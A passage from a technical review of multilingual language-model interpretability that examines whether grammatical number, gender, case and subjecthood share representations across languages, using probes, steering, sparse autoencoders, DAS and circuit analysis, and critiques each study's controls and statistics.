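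The cause of the failures is unknown. Basque had the fewest training pairs and still reached 75.5%, which is evidence against a shortage of examples, although 180 pairs may be enough for some languages and not for others. Tokenization could be the cause if the agreement ending falls in a later token than the one the probe reads, but Finnish also puts agreement at the end of the verb, and its probe was the best. Hindi's score is too far below 50% to be chance (p = 0.006), and Rahbar suspects inverted labels or the wrong token. However, labels inverted throughout would not lower the score, because the probe would learn the inverted labels.

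Rahbar then tested whether the probes' directions affect the model. For each ordered pair of languages, Rahbar added one language's direction to the activations while the model processed the other language, and measured how much this increased the model's preference for the grammatical sentence, compared with random directions of the same size. A language's own direction increased the preference by 6.21 nats more than a random one, multiplying the odds of the grammatical sentence by about 500. Another language's direction added 2.85 nats, a factor of about 17, and had a larger effect than the random directions in 223 of the 272 pairs.

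If distant languages shared less, this steering effect should shrink with distance. The table shows each correlation with distance and two p-values for it, one treating the 272 pairs as independent observations and one treating the 17 languages as the units.

| Measure correlated with distance | Correlation | p, counting pairs | p, counting languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe transfer | −0.66 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |
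| Steering effect | +0.08 | 0.18 | 0.586 |
| Effect of random directions | +0.24 | 0.0002 | 0.081 |
| Steering minus random | −0.22 | 0.0006 | 0.155 |
| Same, controlling for probe transfer | +0.11 | 0.072 | 0.455 |

The 272 pairs are not independent because they come from only 17 languages, each of which appears in 32 pairs. If Turkish is unusually easy to disturb, all 16 pairs in which the model reads Turkish shift together. To allow for this, Rahbar shuffled the language names in the table of distances, left the steering results unchanged, and recomputed the correlation 10,000 times. About 15.5% of the shuffles gave a correlation at least as strong as the real one, so the trend could easily be due to chance, though it looked almost certain when the pairs were treated as independent. Among the 13 languages with working probes, the correlation was only −0.09.

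The random directions may have been too weak a comparison. All 17 languages' directions outperformed random ones on average when used to steer the other languages, including the four from probes that could not detect agreement in their own language. Those four probes may have learned something useful, but any trained direction may also disturb the model more than a random one because it lies along directions in which the activations vary. Rahbar names probes trained on shuffled labels as a stricter control.

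The study covers one model, one grammatical phenomenon, one layer and one token position, so probes might work for all 17 languages at another layer. Shuffling the names treats the languages as interchangeable, although Hindi and Urdu are closely related. With so few languages, the study could easily miss a modest decline in steering with distance.

Similarity scores need controls as well. In a separate experiment on brain scans, Rahbar found that a set of 627 sentence representations with 128 dimensions had a CKA of 0.204 with a shuffled copy of itself. With other numbers of dimensions, this chance score was also close to the number of dimensions divided by the number of sentences. If this holds for comparisons between languages, two languages with few parallel sentences will look more similar than two with many.

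### A design that answers these objections

To test whether tense probes transfer less well between distant languages, researchers should start by choosing a sample that includes distant languages with plenty of pretraining text and close ones with little. Otherwise, poor transfer between distant languages could be due to worse probes rather than distance.

To compare how well probes detect tense across languages, researchers would use the same sentences in every language, have native speakers check the labels on the translations, and draw equally many examples of each tense. They would test only distinctions that all the languages make. A second test on untranslated text from a single genre would show whether the result depends on translation. They would use development data to choose the token or pooling method for each language, and would also report the results for the alternatives.

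Each language needs its own baselines. The share of the largest class is one, and a probe on a model with random weights, as Chi and colleagues used, is another. Control labels, which Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019, catch a different error. Researchers give each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, and train the probe on those labels. If it does nearly as well as on the real ones, it may be memorising words. (Serikov and colleagues describe averaging five runs as a control task, but averaging only reduces noise.)

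Before testing transfer, researchers should check that each probe clearly beats these baselines in its own language. Otherwise, even a normalised score like the one for Chi and colleagues' probes becomes meaningless. In Rahbar's Turkish data, the Turkish probe scored 0.7 points below the baseline, so a probe from another language that scored 55%, 5 points above the baseline, would get a normalised score of about −700%. The results should list languages that fail the check as "not measurable" rather than as cases of poor transfer.

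When testing for statistical significance, researchers can shuffle or resample whole languages, and preferably whole language families, because related languages such as Hindi and Urdu are not independent cases. They can also model the source and target languages separately, since transfer is not always equally good in both directions. Supporting a claim about languages in general requires testing more languages, since adding sentences only makes each language's score more precise.

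## Are gender, number, case and subjecthood encoded in the same way across languages?

Chi and colleagues found clusters in mBERT that grouped subjects from several languages together. But languages differ in which nouns they treat as subjects and in how they divide up gender and case. If a model has the same direction for "subject" or "masculine" in every language, that direction may represent something these systems have in common. It could also represent a simpler property that tends to occur with the category, such as being alive or coming first in the sentence.

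### How languages differ

Number is the simplest of the four categories. *Dogs* is plural, and verbs can show number as well: the dog barks, the dogs bark.

Gender sorts nouns into classes that other words have to match. Spanish has *la luna blanca* (the white moon) but *el sol blanco* (the white sun), because *luna* is feminine and *sol* masculine. Grammaticon's *Number of genders* quotes the linguist Greville Corbett, who holds that a language has gender only if other words change in this way. Corbett explains in Grammaticon's *Sex-based and non-sex-based gender systems* that the classes always overlap with some feature of meaning, usually biological sex and otherwise animacy (roughly, whether something is alive).

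Case changes a noun's form to show its role in the sentence. In German, *der Hund* (the dog) is a subject and *den Hund* is an object. English does this only with pronouns, such as *she* and *her*.

To compare subjects across languages, linguists distinguish three roles. In "the lawyer chased the dog", *lawyer* is the transitive subject (A) and *dog* is the object (O). In "the lawyer laughed", *lawyer* is an intransitive subject (S). German is a nominative-accusative language, so S has the same form as A. In an ergative language, S has the same form as O, as if English speakers said "she chased him" but "her laughed". In Basque, which is ergative, "the man" is *gizonak* when he sees someone, but *gizona* when he arrives or when someone sees him.

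Some languages mix the two systems. In Hindi, as *Controlled Evaluation of Syntactic Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models* (2024) explains, the subject takes the ergative marker *ne* only if the sentence is transitive and perfective, which roughly means that it describes a completed action. WALS's *Alignment of Case Marking of Full Noun Phrases*, a map of 190 languages, lists 52 as nominative-accusative and 32 as ergative, while 98 don't mark the difference on nouns. (Linguists call this property "alignment", which has nothing to do with aligned representations.)

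### Subjects and objects in mBERT

In *Deep Subjecthood*, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2021) tested whether mBERT's representations reflect these systems. For each of 24 languages, they took 1,012 transitive subjects and 1,012 objects from a treebank, leaving out pronouns and the subjects of passive sentences. They then trained a small neural network to classify each noun as subject or object from its mBERT vector. In layers 7 to 10, the classifiers were more than 90% accurate for most languages. On languages they were not trained on, the layer-10 classifiers averaged 82.6%.

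The training data contained no intransitive subjects, and the classifiers could label them only as transitive subjects or as objects. Most classifiers labelled them as transitive subjects. The classifiers for Basque, Hindi and Urdu, the three languages in the sample with full or partial ergative systems, labelled more of them as objects.

Within Basque, the ending *-k* alone could explain this. In the singular, it appears on transitive subjects but not on objects, so a classifier that relied on it would label *gizona* as an object even in "the man arrives". But English nouns don't have this ending, and the three classifiers also labelled more intransitive subjects as objects when tested on other languages. The estimated difference in probability was 0.11 (p < 0.05). Papadimitriou and colleagues conclude that mBERT's vectors for nouns in transitive sentences reflect the language's system,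 even though a transitive sentence can't show which system the language has.

This evidence comes from only three languages, and Hindi and Urdu are closely related. The classifiers for Finnish and Estonian, which are not ergative, also placed intransitive subjects relatively close to objects. Inaccurate classifiers might produce the same pattern because their predictions tend to be closer to 50% for every noun. Papadimitriou and colleagues mention that the Basque classifier was difficult to train. If inaccuracy is the explanation, the three classifiers should also mislabel more *transitive* subjects in other languages.

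None of the three classifiers behaved in a fully ergative way. The researchers think this is because most of mBERT's training languages are nominative-accusative. *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models on Georgian Case Alignment* (2026) similarly suggests that models do worst on Georgian's ergative case because it is rare in the training text and across languages.

### Separating a noun's role from its meaning and position

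The mBERT classifiers' predictions depended on animacy and case as well as grammatical role. Among nouns with the same role, the classifiers gave animate nouns a 16% higher probability of being transitive subjects than inanimate ones. Nominative or ergative case raised the probability by 15%. The classifiers did not clearly classify the subjects of passive sentences, such as *lawyer* in "the lawyer was chased by a cat", where the lawyer is the grammatical subject but the cat does the chasing.

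Papadimitriou and colleagues interpret this as evidence that mBERT represents subjecthood as a matter of degree, as some linguists do. But a classifier can also produce this pattern when the model encodes role and animacy separately. People and animals are more often subjects than objects, so animacy helps a classifier identify subjects even if a purely grammatical direction is available. The 16% could therefore reflect the training examples as much as mBERT.

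A better test uses nouns in unexpected roles. In *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022) trained probes on English BERT and GPT-2 to distinguish subjects from objects in ordinary English sentences. They then tested the probes on nouns whose role differed from what the word alone would suggest, such as inanimate subjects. In the early layers, the probes mostly relied on the word itself and misclassified these nouns, which average accuracy concealed because most nouns have the expected role. In the later layers, the probes classified them correctly, and could even distinguish "the chef chopped the onion" from "the onion chopped the chef", which contain the same words.

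Position could still explain this, since English subjects usually come first. So the researchers also trained and tested probes on sentences in which they had moved words by up to two places. This keeps each noun's rough position but destroys the grammar. Accuracy on the unexpected nouns fell to about chance, so rough position is not enough. But English marks subjects by exact word order, so English alone can't separate order from role, while a cross-lingual test could. For example, German allows *den Hund jagt der Anwalt* (the lawyer chases the dog), with the object first. An English-trained probe that had learned only order would label *Hund* as the subject.

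### Features for gender, tense and case

A classifier can combine information from every coordinate of a vector, so it is hard to tell what the classifier relies on. Individual coordinates, or neurons, are not much easier to interpret. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) mentions a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

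A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$x\approx b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i$$

Each v_i is a direction called a feature, f_i(x) is how strongly that feature is active, and b is a constant vector. For example, the vector for *dogs* might be b plus 3 times an "animal" direction plus 2 times a "plural" direction. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the f_i, which pushes most of them to zero. Training doesn't specify what the features mean, so researchers have to infer this from the text that activates them. The penalty also makes the active features too weak, so Brinkmann and colleagues used a "gated" version, which determines separately which features are active and how strongly.

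They trained autoencoders on the middle layers of Llama-3-8B, whose training text is more than 90% English, and Aya-23-8B, which was built for 23 languages. Each autoencoder has about 33,000 features, eight times the number of dimensions in the layer. They also trained a linear probe for each concept and language, such as masculine gender in French, to detect the concept in a sentence.

They then estimated how much each feature affected each probe, using attribution patching, a fast approximation of activation patching:

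$$\text{effect of feature } i\approx\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}\,\bigl(f_i^{\text{patch}}-f_i^{\text{clean}}\bigr)$$

Here m is the probe's score, and the two values of f_i come from the original input and a comparison input. The slope says how fast the score changes with the feature, so one calculation covers all the features instead of one run for each. (The version they used adds up slopes at ten points to be more accurate.)

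For each probe, they kept the 32 features with the largest effects. Up to half of these features were shared across languages, depending on the concept. Feature 22860 was among the most influential in all 15 languages with grammatical gender. For masculine gender, past tense and accusative case, most of the features kept were in the top 32 for only a few languages, while a few were in the top 32 for nearly all of them.

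Removing every feature listed for at least two languages reduced the Llama probes' average accuracy to 61%, close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features reduced it to 64%. So the probes for all the languages rely mostly on the same small set of features.

Some of the sharing could come from the method. Brinkmann and colleagues gave the probes the sum of all the token vectors in a sentence, which tends to grow with the length of the sentence. Longer sentences are also more likely to contain a past-tense verb or an accusative noun, so a feature that is active on most words could help many probes. If this explained most of the overlap, probes for different concepts should share features too. They shared 13.9% on average, so length is probably not the main explanation. (Masculine and singular shared 40.6%, perhaps because words such as French *il* are both.)

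A second concern is that the autoencoders were trained mostly on English text, so they had little chance to learn a feature useful only for Hebrew or Polish. However, their reconstructions worked reasonably well in other languages. Replacing Llama's activations with these reconstructions recovered between 81% (Chinese) and 93% (French) of the prediction performance lost when the activations were set to zero.

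### Changing the grammar of a translation

Brinkmann and colleagues then tested whether the features affect what the model writes. They had the model translate between English, French, German and Turkish while setting one feature for tense, number or gender far above or below its normal range. Afterwards they removed the intervention and ran the probes on the translations. Changing one feature often changed the grammar of the translation, for example from present to past tense, and rarely changed the other concepts.

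This is much better evidence for a shared mechanism than the probe results, because the model's output changed in several languages. But for some concepts one feature was often not enough, and the researchers had to tune the strength for each concept and language. Sometimes the output degenerated. Some features with a large effect on the probes also had much less effect on the text.

*Recurrence Is Not Enough* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap for features that start a translation. In each of two Gemma models, 22 features were active in all four language settings tested, but only one clearly affected translation quality. Doubling that feature improved translations, and removing it generally made them worse. In Gemma 3, another six features had smaller effects in the expected direction in all four settings. A feature that recurs across languages may therefore have little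 effect in any of them.

### Grammatical gender or male and female?

The gender examples in Brinkmann and colleagues' translation test were about people. In English, the model had to continue "When Sam was at the park" with *he* and "When Sarah was at the park" with *she*. A feature that tracks whether a person is male would be enough to pass this test, even if it didn't encode the grammatical gender of masculine nouns like *sol*. Most gender systems are based partly on sex, so such a feature could also help a gender probe in many languages.

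In *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, Xiao and Li (2026) separated grammatical from semantic gender by estimating the gender direction from inanimate nouns only, about 6,000 each in Spanish and French. They put the nouns into neutral template sentences and subtracted the average feminine vector from the average masculine one. They compared directions by how well removing each one hid the gender of inanimate nouns while preserving the difference between pairs such as *actor* and *actriz*. The simple subtraction worked better than two trained classifiers, and templates worked better than Wikipedia sentences. But the articles in the templates agree with the noun, so the direction may partly reflect a nearby *el* or *la*.

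The most useful nouns for a cross-lingual test of gender are those whose gender changes in translation. The word for "moon" is feminine in Spanish (*luna*) and masculine in German (*Mond*), while the word for "sun" is masculine in Spanish (*sol*) and feminine in German (*Sonne*). A probe trained on Spanish that classifies *Mond* as feminine has learned something about the noun's meaning. But if it classifies *Mond* and many other such nouns correctly, the two languages probably share a direction for gender itself.

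### Do languages use the same neurons?

Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues (2022), in *Same Neurons, Different Languages*, looked for individual neurons that encode the same grammatical category in different languages. They studied 43 languages and 14 categories, using mBERT and two sizes of XLM-R, a later multilingual encoder. For each language and category, they found the 50 neurons in the last layer that were most informative together, then counted how many of these each pair of languages had in common. On average, pairs shared about 20%, or 10 neurons, whereas two random sets of 50 from mBERT's 768 neurons would share about three.

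The table shows the percentage of language pairs with significantly more overlap than chance.

| Category | Language pairs | mBERT | XLM-R base | XLM-R large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 666 | 40% | 51% | 74% |
| Gender | 378 | 15% | 32% | 19% |
| Tense | 325 | 8% | 23% | 12% |
| Case | 300 | 10% | 18% | 17% |

Overlap was generally lower for categories with more possible values. This makes sense for case, since the neurons that best separate German's four cases may not be the best for Finnish, which has more. Overlap was also higher between closely related languages and for languages with more pretraining text. Stańczak and colleagues suggest that smaller models share more because they have less capacity, but for grammatical number the larger models shared more.

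Two languages that share neurons may not share a direction, since they could use the same neurons with opposite signs, like the swapped French animals in the first section. Some neurons may also be informative about almost everything, which could be checked by comparing, for example, the neurons for number in one language with those for tense in another.

In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) selected the 1% of a model's neurons that responded most differently to correct and incorrect agreement. In Gemma 3, the English and Russian sets overlapped by 10% and the English and Chinese sets by 2%, compared with 1% for random sets. Across 57 languages, those with more similar syntax shared more neurons. As a control, the researchers also swapped in a different noun or verb without breaking the grammar. The neurons that responded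 to this swap overlapped by 13% with the English agreement neurons, so some of the 10% shared with Russian could come from neurons that respond to odd sentences in general. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) similarly found that attention heads were more alike between languages whose verbs visibly agree with their subjects.

### Bilingual models and translated words

Existing models are trained on more text in some languages than in others. To avoid this, Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*, trained small GPT-2 models, each on English and one of 15 other languages, with equal amounts of text available for each language. They introduced English at the start or after 16,000, 32,000 or 48,000 of the 64,000 training steps. In each model, they identified the neurons that responded most strongly to correct rather than incorrect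 English sentences. They then checked whether models with similar first languages used the same neurons for English.

When models were trained on both languages from the start, overlap was not significantly correlated with the syntactic distance between the first languages (a correlation of 0.12, p = 0.225). When English was added later, overlap decreased as distance increased, with correlations of −0.23 to −0.26. Adding a translation into the first language before each English sentence strengthened the correlation to as much as −0.37. Issam and colleagues conclude that a dominant first language shapes which neurons a model uses for English grammar.

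The correlations are weak, and the p-value of 0.021 for −0.23 appears to treat all 105 pairs of models as independent, although the pairs come from only 15 languages. When Rahbar's study corrected for this problem, a correlation of similar size was no longer significant. It is also unclear how well neurons can be matched between separately trained models. Issam and colleagues describe the models as independently initialised, and if so, a neuron's position in one model does not indicate its role in another. They did control for the overlap found in untrained models when computing the correlations.

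Their experiments with different preceding sentences are more useful for separating grammar from vocabulary. A first-language sentence from the same grammatical category but with different words corrected fewer of the model's errors than a direct translation did, and caused more new ones. It did about as badly as an unrelated sentence. A translation with its words shuffled corrected about as many errors as the intact one but caused many more new ones. The benefit therefore seems to come mostly from the translated words, and similar grammar alone adds little.

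Translated words could help a transferred probe in the same way. If *dogs* is in the English training data and *perros* is in the Spanish test data, the probe may label *perros* plural because its meaning matches a word that was plural in training. Stańczak and colleagues prevented forms of the same word from appearing in both training and test data, but only within each language. For a transfer test, researchers would also need to separate translations, for example by training on English words for animals and testing on Spanish words for tools.

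## Does the model use the shared subspaces that probes find?

After "the men near the cabinet", an English sentence continues with *are*, not *is*. In every layer of a model, a probe can probably detect from the vector at *men* that the subject is plural, because the word itself is plural. But a decoder predicts the verb from the vector at *cabinet*, so attention has to carry the subject's grammatical number there. Once it has, changing the vector at *men* in a later layer no longer affects the verb, although a probe on that vector would still score well. So even if the same probe works in two languages, the model may not use the probe's direction in either of them.

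### Swapping one component

Ordinary activation patching replaces a whole vector, which carries the noun's meaning as well as its number. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a direction and replaces only the vector's component along it. ("Alignment" here means matching a concept to part of a network, not matching two languages.) The direction can involve every neuron a little, whereas earlier methods assumed that each concept had its own group of neurons and searched through the possible groups by brute force.

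Let b be the vector at some position and layer for "the man near the cabinet", and let s be the vector at the same place for "the men near the cabinet". Let a be a direction of length 1. DAS replaces b with

$$b' = b + (a\cdot s - a\cdot b)\,a$$

Suppose b is (1, 2), s is (3, −2) and a is (0.6, 0.8). The component of b along a is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2, and the component of s is 0.2. Replacing 2.2 with 0.2 moves b by −2 times a, to (−0.2, 0.4). This vector has the plural sentence's component along a and the singular sentence's component perpendicular to a.

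The rest of the network then runs on the altered vector. Training adjusts *a* to make "are" more likely while keeping the model's weights fixed. If *a* works on new sentence pairs, the model's choice of verb depends on that component. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as activation patching in a transformed set of axes.

### Directions learned in one language and used in another

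In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) learned such directions in one language and applied them unchanged in others. They covered 15 languages, though not every language has every construction. They tested mGPT and tiny-aya-base, each built for more than 60 languages, and two sizes of Llama 3.2.

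| Construction | Languages | English sentence pair | Predicted tokens | New vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number agreement | 12 | The man / The men near the cabinet | is / are | has / have |
| Pronoun gender | 13 | James / Mary lied because | he / she | – |
| Embedded question | 7 | I know that / what she saw | the / full stop | a / comma |

They trained a separate direction for each layer and for three positions in the sentence, in 100 steps of four sentence pairs each. The score measures how much the swap raises the probability of the other sentence's token relative to how much it lowers the original token's.

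In one control, they replaced *is* and *are* with the unrelated words *dog* and *give*, which a direction for grammatical number should not affect. In a second control, they applied each direction to the other two constructions. Transfer between languages beat both controls in every model, for every construction and at every position. The directions worked at the subject in early layers and at the last word before the verb in late layers, as would be expected if attention carries the number from the subject to that word.

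Transfer was weaker between languages with less similar grammar. When typological distance rose by one standard deviation, the score fell by 0.32 to 1.04, depending on the construction and position. Language family predicted transfer less well, as transfer within a family was significantly stronger than transfer to all languages in only 13 of 36 combinations of model, construction and position.

The trend with distance is less certain than its p-values (all below 0.001) suggest. The regression accounts for some languages transferring better overall, but it counts each language pair once per model, as if the four models gave independent evidence about that pair. It also seems to include each language's score on itself, at distance zero, which would steepen the slope. This might be why the slope was steepest for embedded questions, where scores within a language were especially high. Rahbar's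 steering experiment, which used languages as the units of analysis, found no clear decline with distance.

Model size had no significant main effect, but with only four models this is weak evidence that size doesn't matter. The estimate was positive at seven of the nine positions, and the largest was 0.55, about as big as many of the effects of distance. Distance had a stronger effect in larger models at three of the six positions for agreement.

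It is also unclear which kind of similarity matters, because languages with similar grammar tend to share more tokens and more words with a common origin, and Boguraev and colleagues did not have enough data to separate these. In mGPT, languages typologically closer to the others tended to transfer better in both directions, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.85. The correlations between transfer and the amount of training text were 0.23, 0.72 and 0.20. The researchers conclude that the amount of text matters little, but the 0.72, for pronoun gender, doesn't fit that conclusion well, and each correlation rests on only 7 to 13 languages.

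### Does the direction only link translated words?

The sentences in different languages closely match, so a direction could work by linking *is* with Italian *è* and *are* with *sono*, without representing grammatical number. To test this, Boguraev and colleagues used the same directions and sentences but measured the effect on other verbs. A direction that linked only the translated forms of "to be" would not make the model switch from *ha* (has) to *hanno* (have).

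For number agreement, transfer to the new verbs still beat both controls in every case. For embedded questions, it beat the other-construction control in every case but the unrelated-word control in only 4 of 12. The researchers think this is because there were few languages and because they divided each score by the unusually high within-language score. They could not test pronoun gender because not every language has a good substitute for *he* and *she*.

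This is good evidence that the number direction is not tied to particular verbs. But the new vocabulary replaces only the words the model predicts. The subjects, such as *man* and *uomo*, are still translations of each other, which a stricter test would avoid.

Boguraev and colleagues also argue that if the directions only linked translations, transfer would not depend on typological distance. But it might still depend on distance, because distant languages in their data share fewer words with a common origin, and such words could make translations easier to link.

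### Agreement neurons

Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022) found much less sharing in an earlier study that intervened on single neurons, *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*. They set one neuron at a time to the value it would have if the subject were plural instead of singular, then measured the relative change in the ratio of the plural verb's probability to the singular verb's. If changing a neuron raises this ratio from 0.10 to 0.12, for example, its effect is 0.2.

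They compared the 30 neurons with the largest effects in each language. In XGLM, a decoder, English and French shared significantly more of these neurons than expected by chance, but most were specific to one language. In mBERT, the overlap was mostly not significant. They chose languages similar to English, where sharing seemed most likely.

The mBERT result is surprising, since Chi and colleagues' syntactic probes transferred between languages in the same model. Perhaps mBERT doesn't use the subspace that those probes found, or perhaps it does and Mueller and colleagues' method missed it. Thirty neurons are only 0.3% of the 9,984 they tested, and a shared direction can be spread over thousands. DAS could find such a direction.

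Kryvosheieva and colleagues deleted the 1% of neurons that responded most to each of 67 English constructions. Accuracy fell by 7.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.7 when they deleted random neurons. These neurons therefore matter in English, but it remains untested whether the ones shared with Russian or Chinese matter in both languages.

### Shared circuits

A circuit is a set of components that together carry out a task. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2024) used activation patching to find the circuit for number agreement in Google's Gemma 2B. In both English and Spanish, an attention head in layer 13 writes the subject's number into the vector from which the model predicts the verb. The head's output varies mostly along one direction, with singular subjects at one end and plural subjects at the other. A neuron in the same layer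 takes positive values for plural subjects, which makes *are* and *were* more likely, and negative values for singular ones, which makes *is* and *has* more likely.

When they added the English direction to the head's output on Spanish sentences with singular subjects, the model switched to plural verbs. Subtracting it on sentences with plural subjects made the model switch to singular verbs. The most likely words other than verbs hardly changed. They found the direction with principal component analysis, which identifies the direction of greatest variation without using the model's predictions, so the result can't come from searching for a direction that flips the verb. They did, however, tune how much of the direction to add or subtract.

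They found a similar head in Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 2B. In Gemma 2 2B, the English direction weakened the preference for the correct Spanish verb, but completely reversed it only for plural subjects. All three models come from one family, and English and Spanish are fairly similar.

*The Same But Different* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compared English with Chinese on sentences like "Susan and Mary went to the bar. Susan gave a drink to", which should continue with *Mary*. In the multilingual model BLOOM-560M, some attention heads detect the repeated name, others suppress attention to it, and others copy the remaining name. The heads that were active in English were mostly active in Chinese too, with a correlation of 0.72. Within English, the correlation between this task and a past-tense task was 0.48, so a good part of the overlap between languages probably comes from heads that are useful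 for almost any task.

They also found nearly the same circuit in two models trained separately, one on English and one on Chinese, so similar circuits can arise without any shared training. Showing that one component of a multilingual model serves two languages therefore requires a further test, such as using an English direction to change a Spanish verb.

In the past-tense task, Qwen2-0.5B shared only part of its processing between English and Chinese. English verbs change in the past tense (*walk*, *walked*), while Chinese verbs keep the same form. In both languages, the model used attention heads that copy the verb from earlier in the prompt. In English alone, it also relied on the last feed-forward layers, which transform each vector separately. Removing these layers cut the share of correct top predictions from 58% to 18% in English, but only from 25% to 24% in Chinese. However, the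 Chinese task was hard for the model even with these layers in place.

*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* extends the comparison to 29 languages and five model families by patching attention heads in prompts for a verb's conjugation. English heads most resembled those of languages with rich agreement when the contrast involved the third person singular, the only form in which most English verbs change. Which heads a model shares across languages may therefore depend on whether a sentence requires a verb ending, even within one language. But the prompts resemble a grammar-book table more than ordinary text. The main comparison also ignores whether a head's effect is positive or negative, so it counts a head as shared even if the head promotes the right form in one language and suppresses it in another.

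### Similar features that can't be exchanged

If two languages activate similar features, one might expect that swapping the features' values between them would not disturb the model. Bogdanov and Huang (2026) tested this in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, using mathematics problems that five models could solve in each of six languages.

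For each layer, they trained two sparse autoencoders, an ordinary one and one with an extra penalty that made the features for the same problem similar across languages. For each feature active in both languages of a pair, they then replaced its value in one language with its value in the other. They measured how much these replacements changed the model's next-token probabilities at the end of its reasoning, and divided this change by the number of features replaced.

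| Model | Active features shared, ordinary autoencoder | Average rise in CKA with the penalty | Layers where swaps became less disruptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11–62% | 0.19 | 11 of 11 |
| Qwen3-4B | 13–51% | 0.23 | 14 of 14 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4–6% | 0.57 | 7 of 17 |
| Phi-3-mini | 1–17% | 0.24 | 7 of 20 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87–96% | 0.33 | 0 of 16 |

The penalty raised CKA at nearly every layer but made swaps less disruptive at only 39 of 78 layers. Llama had the largest gain in similarity, but swaps became less disruptive at fewer than half of its layers. In Gemma, two languages shared about 90% of their active features even without the penalty, yet swapping the values changed the top prediction in 18 to 63% of cases, depending on the layer. Two languages can therefore activate the same features at values that are not interchangeable.

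Bogdanov and Huang conclude that researchers should not use geometric similarity as a proxy for interchangeability. The results support this, but they are less informative about how much the models themselves share. The penalty changes the autoencoder but not the model, so a higher CKA here means a different description of the same activations. The Qwen results also look better than they are, because the penalty increased the number of features swapped. Total disruption, which is the score multiplied by that number, still rose in 6 of the 25 Qwen layers.

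The study has only one solution per problem and language, so the same-language control appears to swap a solution with itself. Swapping between two English solutions that explain the same problem's steps differently might also be disruptive. Many of the most widely shared features respond to the end of a sentence or to phrases that introduce the answer, so they may have little to do with reasoning.

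### What the interventions leave open

DAS is a supervised search, and a flexible enough search can succeed even when there is nothing to find. *CausalGym* (2024) found that a variant of DAS had a substantial effect even on a model with random weights, so it compares the effect on real labels with the effect on arbitrary ones, such as *dog* and *give*. Boguraev and colleagues took these words from *CausalGym* and tested their existing directions on them, but did not train new directions to see how well DAS could do on arbitrary labels. Transfer across languages offers some protection, because a direction that exploits quirks of the English sentences has no obvious reason to work in Bulgarian.

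*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) classes DAS as a method that starts from a proposed algorithm and looks for matching parts of the network, so the result depends on what the researchers thought to look for. For example, a direction learned from English sentences separates singular from plural, but Arabic also has a dual, for exactly two. Boguraev and colleagues point out that poor transfer to Arabic could reveal a mismatch but would not show how the model handles the dual.

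Their sentences also follow short templates, with nearly the same word order in every language. In ordinary text the subject can be far from the verb, or come after it. Mueller and colleagues found that different neurons mattered depending on whether other words separated the subject from the verb, so a direction that works for "the men near the cabinet" may not work for every case of agreement.

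Finally, an intervention can have an effect without accounting for all of the model's behaviour. *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) calls features sufficient if activating them improves reasoning in the weaker language, and necessary if suppressing them harms it in the stronger one. Boguraev and colleagues' swaps are closer to a test of sufficiency, because they show that a shared direction can change the verb, but not whether the model needs that direction to choose the right one. Similarly, in Zhang and colleagues' past-tense task, removing the two heads that most strongly favoured past-tense English verbs hardly changed the correct verb's rank.

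## How do models encode a text's language and its grammatical type?

Pires and colleagues found that adding one fixed vector to mBERT's English sentences often made the correct German translation the nearest German sentence. This fits a simple picture, the additive hypothesis, in which a representation is the sum of a language part and a meaning part:

$$h(s)=c_L+m(s)$$

Here h(s) is the representation of sentence s, c_L is the same for every sentence in language L, and m(s) is the same for a sentence and its translations.

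### Subtracting the centroid

Libovický, Rosa and Fraser (2019), in *How Language-Neutral is Multilingual BERT?*, based a method on the hypothesis that a sentence's vector has a language part and a meaning part. If this holds, averaging over many sentences in one language should average out differences in meaning and leave the language part. They averaged the token vectors within each sentence, then averaged the results over thousands of Wikipedia sentences in the same language. They subtracted this average, called the language centroid, from every sentence vector in that language.

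In the three-coordinate model from the first section, the centroid of the English animals is (½, ½, 0) and that of the French animals is (½, ½, 1). Subtracting each language's centroid puts both *dog* and *chien* at (½, −½, 0). If *chien* and *chat* swapped positions, the centroids would stay the same, and *chien* would end up where *cat* is, because centring corrects only a constant shift between languages. Centring can also remove meaning when the samples differ in content. If the French sample contained only dogs, its centroid would be (1, 0, 1), and subtracting it would remove meaning along with language. Wikipedias in different languages cover different topics, so real centroids probably include some meaning too.

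The table shows mBERT's results from the extended study, *On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations* (2020). For the last column, the researchers fitted a linear map on translated sentences instead of centring.

| Task | Unchanged | Centred | Fitted map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying the language (accuracy) | 96.0% | 85.3% | – |
| Finding a sentence's translation among 3,000 (accuracy) | 77.6% | 83.8% | 98.3% |
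| Matching words in English and German sentences (F1) | 0.77 | – | 0.77 |
| Estimating translation quality (correlation) | about 0 | 0.005 | 0.163 |

Centring removed 28% of the retrieval errors, while the fitted map removed 92%. The languages therefore differ by more than a constant shift, which counts against the strict form of the hypothesis.

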